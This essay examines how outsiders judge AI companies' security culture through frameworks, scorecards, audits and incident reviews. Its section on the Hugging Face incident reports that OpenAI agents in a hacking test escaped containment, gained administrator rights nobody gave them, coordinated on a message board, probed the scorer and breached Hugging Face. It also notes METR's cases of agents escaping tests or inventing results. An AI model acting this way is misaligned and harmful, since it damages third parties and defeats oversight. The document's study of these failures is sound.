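Suppose an AI company's policy lets researchers use model weights only through a restricted interface, unless a manager agrees otherwise. By reading the policy literally, we can learn what it requires and of whom. This policy shows that the company has thought about the weights being copied, and that any manager can waive the rule.

To put a published policy in context, an assessor finds out who wrote it, when, and what it replaced. An exception for managers, for example, might have been there from the start, or someone might have added it a week before a launch. The wording would be the same either way, but a late addition would suggest that the launch took priority over security.

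An assessor can also learn from patterns across many documents. An assessor can learn little from one report of weights copied outside the interface, but twelve in a year from four teams suggest that the rule doesn't fit the work or that people don't believe in it. If all twelve concern the same engineer, the assessor should ask why the engineer's manager let the copying continue.

xAI's safety framework, its policy on catastrophic risks from its models, shows how much the context can add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the draft of February 2025 with the final version of August. Where xAI had written "would" in the draft, it wrote "may" in the final version. It also removed specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Someone who read only the final version would notice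 none of this. Even with the context, a reader can't tell whether xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 had crossed them or because it had come to think them badly chosen. Companies seldom explain such changes, though Anthropic did when it rewrote its own policy in 2026.

A policy shows what a company's leaders intended, or wanted others to think they intended, when they approved it. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. A company may also do more than it publishes, especially on security, where a detailed description of its defences could help an attacker. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that publishes little about its security is being careful or has nothing to publish.

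### The study of 12 frameworks

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, published its study of 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025. Its researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from practice in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The possible scores for each criterion are 0% (the framework doesn't mention it), 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

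Three of the criteria concern culture: the tone leaders set, attention to risk in daily work, and whether staff can speak up. The table gives some of the higher scores and the content they were based on.

| Criterion | Company | Score | Relevant content of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Anthropic | 50% | A public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection |
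| Tone from the top | G42 | 50% | An emphasis on identifying and reducing risks early |
| Tone from the top | xAI | 50% | An assurance that xAI "seriously considers safety and security", and warnings about the risks |
| Risk in daily work | NVIDIA | 75% | Risk-aware practices in the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers; interviews with engineers about early warning signs; regular safety drills |
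| Risk in daily work | Anthropic | 50% | Compulsory security training at intervals |
| Risk in daily work | xAI | 50% | A possible survey of employees' views on future developments in AI |
| Speaking up | Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports; protection from retaliation; no non-disparagement agreements that could deter people from raising safety concerns publicly |
| Speaking up | G42 | 90% | Anonymous reports; defined channels for security incidents |
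| Speaking up | xAI | 75% | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who go to the government |

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on attention to risk in daily work. NVIDIA scored highest because it described activities, such as drills and interviews, that an assessor could in principle observe. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory training, though the San Diego experiment suggests that training reveals little about how people behave. xAI also scored 50%, but only for a possible survey that would not ask about habits at xAI.

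### Culture or wording

SaferAI says it takes the frameworks at face value and assesses whether commitments are present, without judging how good they are. It calculated that a company adopting the best commitments of all its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Because the score depends only on the text, a company could reach that score by copying passages from its competitors' frameworks, without changing what its staff do.

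A scorecard can also credit the same few sentences under several criteria. SaferAI counted NVIDIA's safety drills again under its criterion on escalating problems, and the interviews with engineers again under its criterion on challenging management. NVIDIA scored 0% for internal audit, so its framework does not mention anyone independent inside the company checking whether the drills take place.

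xAI's results on security itself are a further reason for doubt. It scored 0% for its measures against theft of its models, because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". A company with a strong security culture might have good reasons to publish so little. But the same framework did better than most on culture, so the two sets of scores can't both be good guides to how xAI protects its weights.

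SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, and the framework then came third overall with 24%. The study discloses this, and nothing suggests that the scoring was dishonest. Still, people who help write a policy tend to include what they consider important, and the scoring criteria reward the same things.

The culture scores therefore seem to measure wording much more than culture. The wording is still useful, because an engineer at Anthropic who suffers retaliation can point to a written promise. SaferAI also published its reasons for each of its 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can check the passage it was based on.

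### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, draws on a wider range of evidence. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered policies, research papers, news reports and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One passage in the index also gives OpenAI a C+, but the main table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both give it a C. The C matches OpenAI's average of 2.28, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

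The index doesn't measure security culture. Its closest indicator is "reporting culture", meaning whether employees feel able to raise safety concerns and expect someone to act on them. The institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights because they rarely disclose this. It also concedes that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

For this indicator, the institute describes a good company as one where at least 70% of staff agree, in an anonymised survey, that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and where nobody has made a credible complaint of retaliation in the past 24 months. This is a sensible standard, although staff who don't reply could again make the survey result misleading. The index cites no such survey for any of the nine companies, so the experts had to judge mainly by disputes that had become public.

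Some of those disputes have little to do with AI or security. The entry for Google DeepMind includes an allegation by a senior saleswoman at Google UK that the company retaliated after she reported a manager's behaviour towards clients. A judge later dismissed all three of her claims. The entry for Alibaba concerns an employee the company dismissed in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. Colleagues who saw these disputes might well hesitate to report a security flaw too, but that is a guess.

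The institute also treats a lack of leaks as a good sign because it suggests that the company resolves concerns internally, but it could equally mean that staff are afraid to talk.

Another part of the index grades whistleblowing policies on 29 points. Anthropic scored 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and the other five companies scored 1 or less. The top four all received full marks for protecting people who report poor risk management, including weak cybersecurity. All nine companies received zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking how reports turn out and how often retaliation occurs.

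The experts found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company went to arbitration to enforce a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

### Do the two scorecards agree?

If both scorecards measured the same quality, they should at least rank companies in a similar order. Five companies appear in both, and each scorecard has a governance section that covers reporting by staff.

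| Company | SaferAI: risk governance | Rank | Future of Life Institute: governance and accountability | Rank | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 1 | B | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35% | 2 | C | 2 | 0 |
| xAI | 16% | 3 | F | 5 | −2 |
| Meta | 15% | 4 | D+ | 4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 5 | C− | 3 | 2 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

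Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. ρ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With n = 5 and Σd² = 8, ρ is 0.6, but two random rankings of five companies would agree at least as well about 18% of the time.

The rankings diverge because the assessors used different criteria and assessed different documents. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for speaking up, partly because xAI promises protection to employees who warn government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". The Future of Life Institute quotes the same promise but gave xAI's policy 1 out of 10, because it looked for 29 specific provisions and found few of them. The pattern was reversed for OpenAI. SaferAI gave it 25% because OpenAI's framework does not commit the company to protecting people from retaliation. OpenAI makes that commitment in a separate policy, which SaferAI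 did not assess and to which the institute gave full marks on this point.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both lists, which is some evidence that they document their governance better than the other three. The order of the other three depends on which documents the assessor reads and how much detail they expect.

### The company questionnaire

The institute's questionnaire does not remove this dependence on published documents. The institute sent it to all nine companies in April 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. It told the companies that it would publish their answers in full, asked them to leave out anything confidential, and let them skip any question. Each company that replied sent one official response, so the answers give management's account and do not show differences between, say, researchers and security staff.

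Of its 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing policies. They cover who may report, to whom, on what subjects and with what protection. They don't cover how many reports staff made in the past year or how many led to a change. A company with an excellent policy could therefore answer all 16 truthfully and look very good even if its staff were too afraid to use the policy.

At least one answer to the questionnaire was unflattering. OpenAI acknowledged that outsiders finished testing its model for safety only after the company had put it into broad internal use. This admission is more believable than a boast because OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from it. The experts criticised the company for leaving that period largely unassessed. Companies that notice the criticism may answer less frankly next time, although the institute gives no points for missing information when it grades whistleblowing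 policies, so withholding information can also lower a company's grade.

### What the rules require

Governments have started to ask for some of the same things. Measure 8.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its indicators include anonymous staff surveys and telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

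Because these indicators are examples, a company could argue that it satisfies the measure without surveying staff. An annual email about the whistleblower policy is easier to prove and cannot produce an embarrassing result. It also reveals much less, since staff can know where to send a report and still be afraid to send it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is also small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so bad publicity would probably hurt a developer more.

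SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of the law, or specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety. If an engineer finds that too many colleagues can copy the weights, and the company's framework limits access to a named group, the engineer can report a violation. If the company promised only "appropriate" security, the engineer would have to argue that the flaw was itself a substantial danger to the public, which is much harder to show. A vague framework therefore lowers the company's risk of a fine and may leave its staff with less protection.

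California's law and both scorecards leave outsiders largely dependent on the company's own account of what it does. Audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, could address this weakness.

### What auditors could examine

How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditors may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check AI companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would assess the whole organisation, including how it protects models and user data from theft and how it makes safety decisions. Depending on the audit's scope, they could interview staff and read governance records, and they could see the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

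The proposal defines four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, relies less on the company's own statements and covers risks across the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. For the next few years, then, an auditor of security culture would have to accept that a determined company could still hide things.

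An auditor could check some claims by random sampling. Suppose a company claims that everyone with access to the weights needs it. If the auditor picks 59 permissions at random and finds a good reason for every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all permissions are unjustified. In a company with 2,000 permissions, nearly 100 could still be unjustified.

The proposal includes a scale for the culture itself, from "pathological" to "generative". The terms come from the American sociologist Ron Westrum, who classified organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. People in a pathological organisation hide problems because managers punish whoever mentions them, while managers in a generative one want to hear about problems and look for the causes. Westrum put bureaucratic organisations in between, where a warning goes to the correct department but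 may well not be passed on.

An auditor could place a company on this scale by picking 20 internal warnings and following each from the first message to the final decision. The two OpenAI employees' emails about unmonitored tests would be an obvious choice, but the auditor should pick most warnings at random. Security and product teams might need separate labels.

Companies have already promised some audits. SaferAI gave G42 90% for committing to annual external audits. It gave Anthropic 75% because the version of Anthropic's policy it assessed promised reviews of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with those instructions could confirm that Anthropic had held its security training, but would have no reason to check whether the training changed anyone's behaviour.

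An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want other ways of paying for audits. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Because culture changes slowly, they suggest examining it in depth periodically, with extra reviews after a serious incident or a major release. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host could notice changes between those examinations.

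The people who assess AI companies from outside are a small group. Two SaferAI researchers contributed to the auditing proposal, and so did Robert Trager, one of the seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. This overlap is unsurprising in a young field and is no sign of bias, but when the three sources agree on what good governance looks like, they shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

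### Compliance and judgement

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Security culture would suffer if staff stopped asking whether a thief could exploit something and asked only whether the rules allow it. A researcher might obey a ban on copying weights but photograph a whiteboard that explains how the company trained the model, because no rule mentions whiteboards. In the IAEA's terms, that researcher shows compliance without ownership, and an auditor working from a checklist would find nothing wrong.

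Legal penalties can also make companies less candid in their internal records. If a written record that the company broke its own framework could lead to a fine, managers have a reason to discuss the problem by phone instead. Incident reports would become less detailed, and document review would become less useful just as more people began to rely on it.

Even so, the case for compliance is strong, because judgement is least reliable under the pressures that AI companies face. An engineer who wants to delay a launch has to persuade busy senior colleagues who want to release the model. A rule with legal force spares the engineer most of that argument, and it also applies to competitors. SaferAI found that several companies measure their risks against their rivals' models, or reserve the right to relax safeguards if rivals don't match them. A legal minimum would limit how far companies could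 weaken their safeguards in response to one another.

Checklists are also good at catching ordinary mistakes. A routine check of settings might have found the misconfiguration in Anthropic's content system without anyone having to think like an attacker.

Strict rules probably make sense where the right action is known in advance, such as removing access when someone leaves a project, with more left to judgement where it isn't, such as what to tell a friend at another company. An auditor can test whether the rules have replaced judgement by asking staff what a rule is meant to prevent. Staff who can describe the theft it is aimed at will probably recognise a similar one that the rule doesn't cover, while those who can only say where to find the policy are less likely to.

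## Investigations after security incidents

After a real incident such as a theft, investigators can find out from logs, messages and meeting notes how staff responded, often hour by hour, whereas an auditor can only ask them how they would respond.

### From one incident to a culture

Investigators start by building a timeline, which should cover what happened and what each person knew at each point. They then look for moments when somebody could have stopped the problem, and ask why nobody did. They can learn much more about culture from a flaw that people knew about and worked around than from one nobody had noticed, because the workaround shows what people had come to accept.

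Suppose a thief copies an AI company's model weights from an old computing cluster. Investigators learn that three engineers knew the cluster allowed direct copying, but each thought another team was about to shut it down. The company may have a habit of leaving security to others, or the engineers may have misunderstood one another about this one cluster. To find out which, the investigators should look at decisions unrelated to the theft, such as whether teams also left it to somebody else to close the accounts of departed contractors. Each additional unrelated example of the habit makes a simple misunderstanding less likely.

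*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes one way known weaknesses persist. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. It refers to a process in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the practice as normal. Engineers had documented damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve.

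A rival explanation is the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the danger against the benefits and knowingly accepts it. Such a manager may leave a memo recording the trade-off, whereas normalisation should leave a series of routine approvals by people who thought they were doing their jobs properly. Investigators who look only for a culprit will see nothing wrong with those approvals.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

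Warnings look clearer to investigators who know an incident followed than they did to staff at the time. A thorough investigation will also find bad decisions at almost any company. If one security decision in ten looks foolish afterwards even at a careful company, investigators who examine 30 decisions there will find three that look foolish on average, which is enough to make the company seem careless. Investigators should therefore state how many decisions they examined, and ideally examine as many at a company that had no incident.

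Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by showing experienced engineers the case file up to the moment of a decision, mixed with files from harmless cases, and asking what they would have done. If most would have made the same choice, the decision is weak evidence of a bad culture at that company, though it may reflect a bad habit across the profession.

The lack of comparison with organisations that drifted towards failure but avoided it is harder to fix. Barkett and colleagues concede that a full record of such drift exists only after the failure. They chose their three cases (Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes) because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. The cases show how organisations drift into disaster, but not how many others drift in the same way without having one.

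Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the signs of drift in AI companies, such as revised safety policies, are equally consistent with learning. As a partial test, they propose checking whether a company's revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitive events such as a rival's launch, which would suggest drift.

### The review of Microsoft

In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, judged Microsoft's security culture in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. Hackers linked to China had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

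The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Anyone who holds such a key can produce digital passes that a system accepts as genuine. Because of a separate flaw, the hackers could use this key to get into almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers obtained the key, but still did not know the answer when the Board finished its work.

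The Board, a joint body of government and industry, interviewed 20 organisations and concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. It gave seven reasons, some of which are much stronger evidence about culture than others.

| Ground | Weight as evidence about culture |
|---|---|
| A series of avoidable errors let the hackers succeed | Moderate: some errors were deliberate choices, but hindsight makes all of them look more avoidable |
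| Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer | Moderate: it shows poor detection, which can have purely technical causes |
| Other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked | Strong: it is a comparison with companies facing the same threat |
| In 2021 Microsoft connected a compromised laptop from a company it had bought | Weak: it concerns one laptop |
| Microsoft left an inaccurate public statement uncorrected for months | Strong: the company knew of the error and had time to think |
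| Another state's hackers reached Microsoft's email and source code, as it disclosed from January 2024 | Weak: the Board had not investigated this intrusion |
| Microsoft's products are critical to national security and the economy | None: this is a reason to expect high standards, not a sign of how staff behave |

The most revealing error dates from 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after a major cloud outage linked to the manual replacement process. The 2016 key, which the company had meant to retire that March, remained valid. A pause of a few weeks would have been reasonable, but two years later Microsoft had still not given the consumer system the automatic replacement it had built for business accounts, and it had no alerts for old keys. The company apparently treated the outage as more urgent than the ageing key.

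The Board can reasonably reject the charge of hindsight because Microsoft had more than a decade's warning. Researchers had linked the same group to attacks on Google and other companies in 2009 and on the security firm RSA in 2011, both of which involved authentication systems. According to the Board, all the other major cloud providers had worked to address that threat in the design of their systems. The Board relied on interviews with those competitors, so inspecting their controls would have made the comparison stronger.

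Similar priorities appear in decisions that had little to do with engineering. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post saying that the hackers had most probably taken the key from a file left behind by a crashed system. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence that such a file had contained the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November, but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had told the Board early in the review that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed the post would have thought that Microsoft knew how the hackers got in. Lawyers and communications staff presumably had more say over the post than the engineers who managed the keys, so the two decisions are fairly independent pieces of evidence.

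Microsoft's extra charge for security logs is another example. The State Department noticed the intrusion through its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which used a log of who had opened its mail. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium service. The Board doesn't include this charge among its seven grounds, although it fits the pattern better than the laptop does. The Board did recommend that cloud providers supply basic security logs at no extra charge.

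In its main recommendations to Microsoft, the Board wanted the chief executive and directors to publish a plan of security reforms with deadlines and to hold senior officers accountable for it. It also suggested that they consider setting new features aside until security had improved substantially. Outsiders can check whether a company has taken these steps, but a general instruction to care more about security would be hard to check.

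The Board also quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, told all employees to "choose security" when it conflicted with new features. Microsoft had therefore stated the right priority 21 years before the intrusion.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test that OpenAI had set them. The main question about culture is why staff who saw early signs of trouble let the test continue. The events in the table come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

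| Date | What happened | What an assessor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Whom did the team tell? |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a security evaluation and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Who had the authority to stop it? |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal software service, and took it offline | Had they seen the June alert? |
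| 7 July | Security evaluations resumed | Who approved this, and on what evidence? |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Did anyone think of OpenAI's own agents? |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluations and connect its agents with the attack | Why did this alert succeed where the June alert had not? |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement | |

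The responders on 27 June knew about the message board. But according to OpenAI, on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or what the agents' communication meant. Barkett and colleagues use the term structural secrecy for this problem, in which the ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it without anyone hiding anything.

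OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have", which admits a failure. The company also conceded there that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Failing to act seems a better description of May and June than missing the signs, since staff had noticed the activity both times.

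The June decision may still have been reasonable. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so odd activity could have looked like the test working as planned. An assessor could show engineers from other companies the alert, along with 19 alerts from harmless evaluations, and count how many engineers would have stopped the run.

The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. Two days earlier, responders had found that agents held administrator rights that nobody had given them. OpenAI removed the credentials involved, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed the evaluations. It had repaired the software but, by its own account, did not yet understand what the agents' behaviour meant for containment. If an employee had obtained the same rights, the security team would presumably have questioned that person before restoring their access.

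Some outside experts had criticised OpenAI's assumptions before it published these details. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor interviewed in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), said the company had relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test. He thought staff should reassess whenever a model gains a new capability. David Buckley, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Governance Intelligence, said that assumptions about containment need to be much stronger than assumptions about obedience. Neither could have known about the restart, but Alabi's criticism fits it well.

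Oversight of the evaluations was also limited. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour during many major training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. It had deliberately left out some other safeguards because a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability, but that reason does not apply to monitoring that only observes. Staff may have thought that less could go wrong in a test environment than in a product.

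If so, the same assumption should appear elsewhere, perhaps as a tendency to protect what customers use more carefully than what staff use. Some evidence supports this. In the Reuters report carried by NDTV, current and former insiders described code that too many colleagues could read and internal tools that nobody regularly reviewed. However, OpenAI did monitor most of its internal coding agents, and it told Reuters that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. The pattern is plausible, but the report came out after the attack, and the attack may have affected what its sources remembered.

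OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart, which suggests that these responsibilities were unclear before. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it, so the new rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue. Barkett and colleagues write that pressure to launch at NASA had shifted the burden in the opposite direction, until engineers had to prove that a flight was unsafe. An assessor could check how often OpenAI's responders pause a run, and how often they declare an alarm false just before the 30 minutes expire.

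Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the incident through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is probably a generous test, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the same incident. Staff also have to act on alerts, and in June they received one but let the run continue. A separate incident in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI supplied all these figures.

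OpenAI publicly disclosed its role a day after connecting its agents with the attack, while Microsoft took months to publicly correct an error it knew about. In both cases, however, a victim noticed the intrusion first.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the incident. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI emphasised that they were looking for solutions online.

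Outsiders with access to the company's records gave a somewhat different account of the agents' motives than OpenAI did. They might also have given a different account of the staff, but their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but did so to assist the company's lawyers. The public therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI for the account of who knew what before the restart.

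The terms of the investigation are also evidence about the company. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

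OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice after they questioned how it had compiled the data and pointed out gaps. They spent six days there in all. A company concerned only with appearances would probably have stopped after the first visit. OpenAI's response would have been even more impressive if it had let the investigators ask who approved the restart.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. METR has already recorded 44 cases in which the big developers' agents misbehaved, such as by escaping from a test or inventing results. Such a list could supply part of the missing comparison if investigators measured the time from first warning to first response in every case. Counting cases per company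 would be misleading, as counting self-reported mistakes is.

### Insiders and detection

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a man who was then an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors charged him with installing an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by NDTV, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A Saudi royal was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to the filing. Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

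In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee on charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

Finding one dishonest employee is almost no evidence about the honesty of the others. If one person in 2,000 would spy on an employer, a company of 5,000 randomly chosen people would have a 92% chance of employing at least one spy, however good its culture.

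An insider case can reveal more about the conditions the insider worked in, especially how much one person could access and whether colleagues noticed. The thousands of pages copied at Google suggest that one person could take a great deal before anything stopped him. If the allegations against the OpenAI engineer are true, ordinary staff had a tool that could show them executives' travel plans, which would fit employees' earlier complaints about wide access.

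Trials are a poor source of evidence on the habits of the defendant's colleagues, though, because the court only has to decide guilt. They are also slow. The Google verdict came 22 months after the arrest, and the company may have changed its practices by then.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". That could be right, because a company with good detection will have more known cases than one that never notices. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a company's security culture is weak or strong. A known case changes the odds as follows:

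new odds of weak culture = old odds × (t_w × d_w)/(t_s × d_s)

Suppose the chance that an insider steals something in a given period is 20% at a company with a weak security culture and 10% at one with a strong culture. Suppose also that the company with the weak culture discovers only 25% of thefts, while the one with the strong culture discovers 80%. The chance of a known theft is then 5% in the weak culture and 8% in the strong one. An observer who started with even odds and then learned of a theft should lower the probability of a weak culture from 50% to about 38%.

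If the police discover the theft instead, and are equally likely to find one at either company, the detection rates cancel out and the probability of a weak culture rises to about 67%. An assessor would therefore need to know how long the recorder had been in the room, and whether a routine search, a colleague's report or an outside tip led to its discovery, before counting it for or against OpenAI.

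## Security against research speed and product deadlines

Staff support for security reveals more when security conflicts with a deadline, because almost everyone favours it when there is time to spare. If a model is due out on Tuesday and the security review needs until Friday, the company has to delay the release or cut the review short, and staff who watch that decision learn what to do next time.

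The organisational psychologist Dov Zohar based his account of safety climate on conflicts like this. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) argues that employees face many policies and practices, some of them contradictory, and infer management's real priorities from the overall pattern rather than from any single rule. If supervisors repeatedly ignore safety problems, or deal with them only when production is on schedule, workers conclude that speed is rewarded more than care. Safety climate, on this account, is the priority that staff think safety has over competing goals, whatever the company has declared.

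Zohar says in Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety* that a company may have a safety statement on the wall, but its workers hear about, and answer for, how much they produce and how fast. Likewise, a security statement gives an organisation's stated priority, but what managers judge people on is much closer to the enacted one. OpenAI's executives faced a conflict between security and deadlines when two employees asked for better monitoring of tests. According to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the employees were told that the models had to come out on time.

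Rewards matter because staff notice who gets them. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on health and safety at work, organisations sometimes declare safety a key value and then reward the opposite. Zohar (2016) imagines workers asking whether a colleague was rewarded for meeting a deadline although he had broken some safety rules. If he was, Zohar argues, workarounds become the rational choice. Suppose a shortcut saves a researcher two days and carries a 5% chance of discovery. A researcher who thinks only of personal advantage will take it unless the penalty seems worse than losing 40 days (2 ÷ 0.05). Few companies punish a first shortcut that heavily, so most have to rely on people who care about more than their own advantage, or make the approved route faster.

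Zohar and Luria also separated the organisation's climate from that of each work group. The organisation's climate affected safety behaviour only through the group's, which suggests that a team leader's reaction to a late project matters more than the chief executive's emails. Where the two climates differed markedly, the group's was better in 84.2% of cases. Zohar and Luria infer that senior managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter than company policy more readily than those who are laxer, though perhaps only while the strictness costs the company little. This may not hold for security in an AI company, because injuries are hard to hide but senior managers might never learn that a team leader had let people copy model weights.

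### Questions that force a choice

Nearly everyone will agree that security is important, so a survey has to mention what security competes with. About a quarter of the 32 items in Zohar and Luria's questionnaire mention lateness, cost, tiredness or some other reason to cut corners. The table adapts four of the 32 items for an AI company.

| Subject of the safety item | Version for an AI company |
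|---|---|
| Top managers' strictness when work is behind schedule | Senior managers insist on the full security review even when a launch is late. |
| Safety in setting production speed and schedules | Senior managers allow time for security work when they set a launch date. |
| Safety behaviour in decisions on promotion | People who break security rules to meet a deadline still get promoted here. |
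| The direct supervisor's refusal to ignore rules when work is late | My team leader refuses to skip security checks when an experiment is late. |

Respondents can still give the flattering answer to all four. A forced-choice item makes this harder: "If a security check were unfinished on the launch date, my team leader would probably (a) postpone the launch or (b) launch and finish the check within a week." Both options have to sound respectable, because hardly anyone would choose "ignore security".

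Forced-choice questions measure only relative priority. A team that takes both security and deadlines seriously could give the same answers as one that neglects both, so a survey also needs some items that measure each separately.

Another approach is to ask workers what their managers said. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, asked seven to nine workers per supervisor about their most recent conversation with that supervisor, including how much importance it gave to safety and to productivity. A randomly chosen group of supervisors received two feedback sessions based on the answers, and a control group received none. Safety climate and independently measured audit scores improved only in the teams whose supervisors received feedback. Safety behaviour changed in both groups, so the feedback can't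 fully explain that change.

The experiment suggests that staff infer priorities partly from everyday conversation, and that the climate can improve within months. An AI company could ask researchers whether security came up when they last discussed a deadline with their team leader.

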